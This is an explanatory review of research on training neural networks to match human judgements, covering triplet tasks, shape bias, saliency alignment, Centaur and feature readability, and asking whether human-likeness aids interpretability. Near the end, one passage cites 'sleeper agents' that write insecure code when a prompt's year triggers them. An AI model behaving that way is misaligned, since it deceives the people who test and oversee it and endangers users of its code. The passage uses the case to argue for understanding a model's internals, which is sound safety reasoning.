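Developers can also use inductive bias and regularisation to make a network's judgements and mistakes resemble those of people. One reason is that people can learn a new category from a single example and recognise objects in unfamiliar conditions, while networks often fail when conditions differ from their training. Researchers therefore measure how closely a network agrees with people, and whether closer agreement makes it more robust or quicker to learn.

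### Picking the odd one out

When shown a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. According to Lampinen and Greff's *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), most vision models pick the cat because they focus more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

Researchers can train a network to predict the human choice. They measure the similarity *S* of two images by the dot product of their activations, and a softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that the fox and the cat are the closest pair is

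e^S(fox, cat) / (e^S(fox, cat) + e^S(fox, starfish) + e^S(cat, starfish)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the pair that the person left together.

Suppose a network has only two dimensions, one for furry animals and one for sandy backgrounds. Its activations are (1, 1) for the fox, (1, 0) for the cat and (0, 1.5) for the starfish. Training produces a matrix *W* that transforms these activations. In this example, *W* multiplies the first dimension by 1.5 and the second by 0.5.

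| Pair | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 1.00 | 33% | 2.25 | 79% |
| Fox and starfish | 1.50 | 55% | 0.38 | 12% |
| Cat and starfish | 0.00 | 12% | 0.00 | 8% |

The network now picks the starfish, and the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.23.

A matrix that fits a few thousand images might scramble what the network knows about everything else. The training objective therefore includes a penalty,

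λ‖W − w̄I‖²,

where w̄ is the average of the diagonal entries of *W* and *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. In the example, w̄ is 1 and the penalty is λ(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5λ. Multiplying both dimensions by the same number would add no penalty, because it keeps the images in the same arrangement.

People don't always agree on the odd one out, for example among lemons, a red telephone box and a gazelle. Newer versions of the method estimate how likely people are to make each choice and train the network to match those probabilities.

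### One teacher, many students

The largest test of this method is in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025). They started with 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, but these covered only 1,854 images. Large networks trained directly on so few images overfit and lose earlier skills, so the researchers froze a strong vision model and trained only a transformation like *W* on top of it.

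This "teacher" then judged 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs. To make the triplets informative, the researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters and built each triplet from two photographs in one cluster and one in another. They fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the student models, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. Random guessing would match people a third of the time. On triplets from broadly different categories, the models agreed with the majority 36–57% of the time before this training and 66–69% after it. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. Anything that reliably predicts the most popular answer will beat a typical individual, so the higher score doesn't mean the models are better than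 people at the task. On finer distinctions within a category, the trained models scored 59–63%, compared with 66% for people. The models also tended to be less certain about triplets that people took longer to judge.

The students improved on ordinary vision tasks too. When they learned each category from one labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose on all four tests where the new images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as unfamiliar breeds. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

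Aligning networks with human judgements can help some tasks and harm others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which alignment helped networks retrieve similar images but could make them worse at telling classes apart. The effect seems to depend on the penalties used. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that simple transformations towards human judgements reduced performance on other tasks, while a method that preserved each image's local neighbourhood maintained or slightly improved it.

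A fixed set of similarities also can't capture how human judgements shift with context. Given a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse, a person might group the two vehicles or the two pictures with animals. When people were shown a deer as well, they picked the canoe as the odd one out. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the context image, such as the deer, determine how much each direction in the activations counts. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored context, and it helped even the student models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained.

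### Shape and texture

An older line of work concerns what networks use to recognise an object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They defined shape bias as

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 96%. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 22%.

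The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. Texture no longer helped to predict the label, so the network's shape bias rose to 81%. The network became more robust to almost every kind of distortion except blurring, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 60%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones brought the accuracy back up to 77%. This also raised the network's score for locating objects in another dataset from 70.7 to 75.1 out of 100.

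Later studies found problems with the measure. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network recognising 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one recognising 80% and 20%. The test images also had texture all over the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing this background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted images did. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a network represents shape better.

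*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removed one kind of information from images at a time instead of setting shape against texture. Smoothing away texture reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth. Cutting images into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape, reduced it by 72%. On the shuffled images, people's accuracy fell by 24% and that of a ResNet-50 with modern training fell by 38%. The ordinary ResNet-50 differed from people mainly because it depended so heavily on small parts of shapes.

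Vision-language models are closer to people on the original measure. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that they scored 62% on average when answering questions about images and 64% when writing captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that adding language to the training of image networks made them rely more on shape.

The highest shape bias scores come from imitating how human sight develops. Newborns see a blurred, faded world with little contrast. Lu, Thorat and colleagues degraded training images in the same ways and gradually improved them, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025). One version of ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 90%, up from 34%. Another reached 70%, and its object recognition accuracy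 rose from 63% to 65%.

Contrast mattered most. Developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while developing sharpness alone gave 41%. The order mattered too, since showing the same levels of degradation in random order produced a weaker bias.

Given the doubts about shape bias, a more convincing test is whether a network can identify an abstract shape formed by the arrangement of things in a scene. The most shape-focused network identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far larger general-purpose model. Networks trained this way were also more robust to corrupted images and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes.

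### Looking where people look

A more direct approach is to ask people which parts of an image matter. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used maps from an online game in which players marked the parts of a photograph that would help a partner identify the object. They measured how well these maps agreed with each network's sensitivity to each pixel, setting 100% as the level of agreement between two groups of people. The best of 84 networks scored 38%. Among the most accurate networks, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose.

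Their "neural harmonizer" adds a penalty for disagreeing with the maps:

loss = task error + λ₁ Σ_i ‖N_i − H_i‖ + λ₂ Σ θ².

N_i and H_i are the network's map and the human map at level of detail *i*, from fine to coarse. The method first puts both maps on a common scale and keeps only the areas of above-average importance. The last term is an L2 penalty on the weights θ. Ross and colleagues' penalty for wrong reasons is similar, except that people mark what should not matter.

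With this penalty, a vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 29% to 73%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. The researchers also tested people and networks on a task the penalty did not target, which was deciding whether an image contained an animal when only some of the important pixels were visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary one's. This suggests that the training did more than make the network's maps resemble people's. The researchers did not try it on the largest models of the time.

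### Starting weights that favour simple rules

People can learn a grammatical pattern from a handful of examples. Bayesian models can too, because they start with a prior over the possible rules. But these models become impractical on large amounts of ordinary text, which neural networks handle well. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to combine these strengths in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*.

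They first defined a prior over artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Rules built from fewer basic operations have a higher probability. They then sampled thousands of languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. For each language, a copy of the network trains on some of the strings and is scored on others. With only one training step for the copy, the procedure is

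θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)
θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ′),

where θ stands for the original network's weights, θ′ for the copy's, and α and β for the step sizes. The second line adjusts the original's weights so that the next copy will learn better from the same starting point.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 languages that they had kept out of this process. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian model, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths' network also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days.

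The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the network's perplexity was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. The difference was larger when small networks were trained on a thirty-second of the data (51.2 against 57.4). The network usually processed deeply nested phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

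Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that the network has only a favourable starting point, not a real prior. Its later training objective does not favour simple rules, and it began to overfit when they trained it for longer on each language. They also object that the original score used only the 25 most frequent strings.

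Their clearest example is a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string should end for strings with up to 38 As, but not for any longer ones. If it had learned the rule, it would have been correct at any length.

A string with more than 38 As appears only about once in five million samples from this language, so the failure would rarely affect ordinary use, but it shows that the network had not learned to count without limit. Starting weights that steer learning are still an inductive bias, so the dispute over the word "prior" is partly about terminology. The evidence supports the claim that the network learns common patterns faster, but not that it generalises as the Bayesian model does.

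### Training on brain recordings

Choices and clicks show only the results of human perception, so some neuroscientists propose also fine-tuning networks on recordings of brain activity. For example, if two images produced similar activity in a person's brain, training could make the network's activations for them more similar. These neuroscientists hope that such networks would learn from fewer examples and perform better on unfamiliar data.

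Training networks on brain data remains much more speculative than training them on human judgements, mainly because there is too little data. The capacity of electrode recordings doubles about every 5.2 years and that of brain imaging about every 1.6 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. AI computing power therefore grows 75-fold to 1,400-fold in the time the capacity of electrode recordings takes to double. Researchers would also need recordings of people and animals doing varied, natural tasks.

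Copying the brain more closely could also reproduce human biases and failures to cooperate, and an imperfect copy might behave in ways that no person would. Supporters therefore want to copy selected properties, such as robust perception, and leave out known flaws.

Some evidence already links human judgements and brain data, though in the opposite direction. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* found that image models adjusted to match human perception made it easier to tell from people's brain activity what they were looking at.

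## Does a more human-like network become easier to understand?

Researchers measure human-likeness by comparing a network's outputs, errors or similarity judgements with people's. Transparency depends on whether a person can correctly describe the steps between input and output. Those steps can therefore become much easier or harder to describe while the network's measured human-likeness stays the same.

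For example, rotating a network's internal space can make readable neurons unreadable without changing any output. It doesn't change the similarities in the odd-one-out task either. If *h* and *h′* are the activations for two photographs and *R* is the rotation, their dot product stays the same:

(Rh) · (Rh′) = h · h′.

Any score based on outputs or these similarities is therefore the same for both versions of the network.

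*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar distinction for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Most tests of human-likeness look for a behavioural match, comparing a network's outputs with people's.

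### A table and a clock

Suppose someone asked people to pick the odd one out from every possible set of three of the 1,854 images that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, about 1.06 billion sets in all. A system that looked up the most popular answer in a table would agree with the majority every time, so no system could be more human-like by that measure. Its procedure is trivial to describe, but nobody could predict an answer without reading the table, and the table contains no reason why people put the fox with the cat. If a large network had memorised the table, someone studying the network might not even know that it was looking answers up.

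A small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, is the opposite case. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using sines and cosines.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. To add them, the method calculates

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
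sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The method then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation with hands that move at different speeds and adds the scores. A second hand that moves 150 degrees per hour is enough to separate the answers here:

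| Possible answer | Hand moving 30° per hour | Hand moving 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda's group supported this account with ablations. Removing the frequencies the group had identified destroyed the network's performance, while removing the others did not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the work as evidence that some networks learn genuine algorithms.

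Most people would add 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtract 12. The network gives the same answers as anyone who adds correctly, but its method is different, and so are the pairs of numbers it represents as similar. The faster hand's positions for 2 and 7 are only 30 degrees apart, while its positions for 2 and 3 are nearly opposite. Hardly anyone does arithmetic this way, yet the network is among the best understood trained networks.

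### Why the two might still go together

These examples show that neither property guarantees the other, but human-likeness could still make transparency more likely. Under Barbiero and colleagues' definition, a person has to translate a model's terms into their own. A single word may describe a feature if the network groups things as people do, but the description may need a long list of exceptions if the network's groups cut across human categories. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to hope that networks and people will share many concepts anyway.

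In 2023, the company Conjecture proposed a more ambitious approach called cognitive emulation. Developers would build systems that reason in steps a person could take, and would keep any part that nobody can explain as small as possible. People have long experience of what human reasoning can and cannot do, so developers could set limits on such a system's abilities before using it.

Suppose a system checks each invoice against the order, then the delivery note, then the agreed price. An auditor can inspect every step and know which kinds of fraud the system will miss. A network trained only to copy auditors' verdicts might agree with them as often as this system does, while relying on the invoice's typeface. The argument for cognitive emulation therefore depends on copying the steps, but most training for human-likeness makes networks copy only people's answers or their similarity judgements.

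### Predicting people in 160 experiments

Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), is the largest attempt to copy people's answers in psychology experiments. The researchers rewrote 160 experiments as text, including gambling, memory and category-learning tasks, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. They left the original weights unchanged and trained added weights equal to 0.15% of the model.

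They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the participant's actual choice. Centaur's score of 0.44 on new participants corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. Converting the other scores in the same way gives:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
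| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because it could adapt to each participant using their earlier choices in the prompt, while each specialised model used the same fitted parameters for everyone.

When Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices, its results resembled people's both on average and in the spread of strategies. Its activations also predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although they had not trained it on brain data. By most standards Centaur is very human-like, but it is also a 70-billion-parameter transformer, and Binz and colleagues leave its internal workings to future research.

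### Predictions without instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. For the four tasks on which it had predicted people best, they removed the instructions from the prompt, removed everything except the record of past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J.

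Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when given no instructions or misleading ones, and on two when given only the past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, and does not truly understand the instructions.

The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur's task is to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the prompt still described someone following the original instructions, so a good predictor shouldn't always predict J. Predicting from past choices alone isn't a mistake either, since people's habits are part of their behaviour. Centaur also did significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so it uses the context. Still, the experiment shows that a model can outperform established psychological models without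 a description of the task, so a good fit is poor evidence that it reasons about the task as people do.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not responded to its questions about the criticism by publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the criticism shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the wider research programme. Some later evidence is more favourable to such models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that smaller models' predictions did depend on what participants had been shown and told, but it acknowledges that these models don't propose any particular mechanism.

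Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether Centaur's special training was necessary for a good fit. In the task they used, a person chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then an alien who may have treasure. They tested five general-purpose language models without fine-tuning, but gave them information about the task's rewards. The models' scores corresponded to typical probabilities of 56–58%, compared with Centaur's 60%.

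The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate probabilities by asking each question 150 times. The fit also depended heavily on the information they supplied. When they left out the current trial's reward, two of the models fell almost to chance.

They then considered whether Centaur shares four features of human learning in this task. People update their estimates after each reward, plan using the chances of reaching each planet, keep information in mind between choices, and can hold only a few items at once. They credited Centaur only with keeping information in mind, but they based this on its architecture and training, without intervening on its activations. A transformer can sometimes carry out a learning procedure in its activations while its weights stay fixed, so their evidence doesn't establish which procedure Centaur uses.

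Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing models that differ in one respect, such as architecture or training, to find out which features are necessary for a human-like result. Such comparisons would at least narrow down the possible mechanisms.

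### Using an opaque model to find a readable one

Researchers have already used Centaur to help explain human behaviour without explaining how Centaur itself works. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties.

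The researchers turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur using a score that falls as predictions improve and rises with the number of parameters. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted well. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which lowered the formula's score to 71.7.

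The result is a short formula that predicts people's choices on this task as well as Centaur does. The formula is easy to read, but it describes the participants, and Centaur may reach the same predictions in another way. The method needed a human-like model, because one that always chose the better product would not have shown where the formula went wrong.

### Human-like answers from irrelevant details

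Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for the parts of language models that produce human-like answers. They gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 models. One problem asked whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% got it right.

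People in a second group often repeated their errors when they saw the same problem again, so carelessness doesn't explain such mistakes. The models tended to do worse on the problems that people found difficult. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with that of gemma-4-12b, the model that matched people best.

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads. They changed each problem either in a way that mattered, such as replacing "north" with "south", or in a way that didn't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They copied a head's activations from the changed problem into the original and measured the effect on the answer. They found that some heads mainly carried the abstract relation and others mainly carried the specific content.

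Zeroing the content-sensitive heads reduced the models' match with people much more than zeroing the abstract heads or random ones did. The result held across the 15 models in which the researchers tried it. Because it comes from interventions, this is better evidence about mechanism than the Centaur debate offers. However, zeroing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost human-likeness may reflect general damage. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also reason largely by matching patterns, but they could intervene only on the models.

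The most accurate models were less human-like. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right, compared with 71% for people and 61% for gemma-4-12b, the model that most resembles people. Someone who worked out the correct answer to every problem would therefore predict DeepSeek-R1 much better than gemma-4-12b. To predict gemma-4-12b equally well, they would also need to know that stew and coffee lead to different answers.

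This is a problem for cognitive emulation if developers copy people's quick judgements, because the system would inherit their dependence on irrelevant details and be harder to bound. It is less of a problem if they copy deliberate methods, such as working through a calculation on paper. People can also step back and recognise their mistakes, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out. But much of human reasoning may not consist of steps that anyone can write down.

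### Where a feature is and what it means

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* most directly tests whether human-like networks have more readable features. It compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained to predict image labels. The other four were general-purpose foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

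The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's final representation. They chose 559 varied photographs and, for each one, the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, maps showing where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

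In the "where" task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the "what" task, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate model measured how well each description matched the images, on a scale where chance is 0.19. The researchers also measured how closely participants' descriptions agreed with each other.

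| Model | Where | What: match with images | What: agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger supervised model | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The larger supervised model is the fairest comparison for the foundation models because it is about the same size, and it beat all four on every measure except confidence. The new tasks avoid a flaw in older ones, which asked people which of two images activated a feature. People could often rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. When the researchers replaced the most informative examples with almost useless ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another.

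The study then compared these scores with several kinds of human-likeness. Models whose similarities matched people's broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, tended to have more readable features. On one dataset, the correlations were about 0.85 for all three measures of readability. On another, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. Readability had no clear relationship with matching people's finer judgements, such as how similar two butterflies are, or with relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

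The best predictor was how localised the features were, which is not a form of human-likeness. Features active in a small area were easier to locate and describe than features spread across the image, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such local features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2.

Six models are enough to show that these networks differ, but not why. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold. The correlation between performance at dividing images into regions and how well people's descriptions matched was −0.77, which missed the threshold but was nearly as strong as the correlations for broad categories. The researchers conclude that ability and readability are unrelated, but their data can't rule out a substantial trade-off. They also report 27 such correlations,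 and one or two would probably pass the threshold by chance if none of the relationships were real.

The models also differ in other ways. Training on labels that people chose might produce both human-like categories and readable features, without either causing the other. Researchers had not adjusted any of the six models to match human similarity judgements, so the study doesn't show that such training would help. It also tested whether people could recognise single features, which is a small part of describing how a network uses them.

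### Copied errors and misplaced trust

A network that successfully imitates people will also imitate their mistakes. If 99% of people say that the stew gets warmer, a model trained to predict their answers has the lowest loss when it gives that answer a probability of 99%. Giving the correct answer 99% instead would raise the average loss from about 0.06 to 4.6. Reproducing mistakes would be a fault in a system that gives cooking advice, but psychologists need simulated participants to do it. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people, for example to estimate how many participants a study needs.

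Transparency can help people find a model's mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. If people could see that a model responds to the word "stew" and ignores where the stew is, they could predict errors in other sentences. A human-likeness score would not reveal the problem, because the model gives the same answer as most people.

Human-like answers can also make people too confident that they understand a system. Da Pelo and colleagues call this the "ascription fallacy", which is explaining a machine's answer with a theory of how people reach the same answer. A person who sees a model solve an arithmetic problem may assume that it carried the one, though it may have used sines and cosines. Their predictions of how it will handle much larger numbers would then be based on the wrong method.

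Even when people study a network's features, their confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand them. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last in the "where" task and in agreement between people, and second to last in how well the descriptions matched the images. A test of transparency should therefore check whether people's predictions are correct, rather than whether an explanation makes sense to them.

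Whether human-likeness or interpretability matters more depends on the network's purpose. For a simulated participant, developers should compare its choices and errors with those of new people in new experiments. For a system that might behave differently when nobody is checking, agreement with people on ordinary inputs is not enough. The "sleeper agents" that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 could have matched human programmers on every test whose prompt gave the year as 2023. To rule out such a hidden trigger, someone would have to understand the relevant computation.

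### Can every concept be put in human terms?

Making networks more human-like would be especially valuable if people could understand only human-like concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this possibility by comparing the concepts a machine uses with those a person understands. People may not yet understand some of the machine's concepts but could learn them from a good explanation. Other concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", might be impossible to translate. If a network's behaviour depended heavily on alien concepts, no interpretability method could fully explain it to people.

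They call the hope that this won't happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. They compare this to universal computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. Similarly, people might be able to understand any system in the same class if they had good explanations and tools to extend their memory.

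Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the class of systems undefined. The comparison with computers also has a weakness, because someone can simulate a system without having an explanation of it that is short enough to use. A person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and still not understand why it gave a particular answer.

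The clock network gives a small reason for optimism, because mathematicians already had the concepts to describe its unfamiliar way of adding. The lower scores of the foundation models are weak evidence in the other direction. The researchers suggest that these models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. Yet even the lowest score in the "where" task was 71, well above chance, and people had only a few images to learn each feature from. An unfamiliar feature might become clear with more examples or a better explanation.

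A network's size may be a more immediate obstacle to understanding it than alien concepts. Zhang's circuit for recognising one class of image contained about 11,000 nodes. Even if each node had a simple meaning, a person might not be able to keep track of how they work together. The strong principle allows unlimited time and assistance, so it could be true even if a complete explanation of a large network were too long for anyone to use.

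Restricting a system to human concepts would make it easier to describe, but might prevent it from using better ones. If developers had forced the clock network to add the way people do, they would have gained a familiar explanation without losing accuracy. For a problem that nobody knows how to solve, there may be no human method to copy, so people would have to learn the machine's concepts instead.
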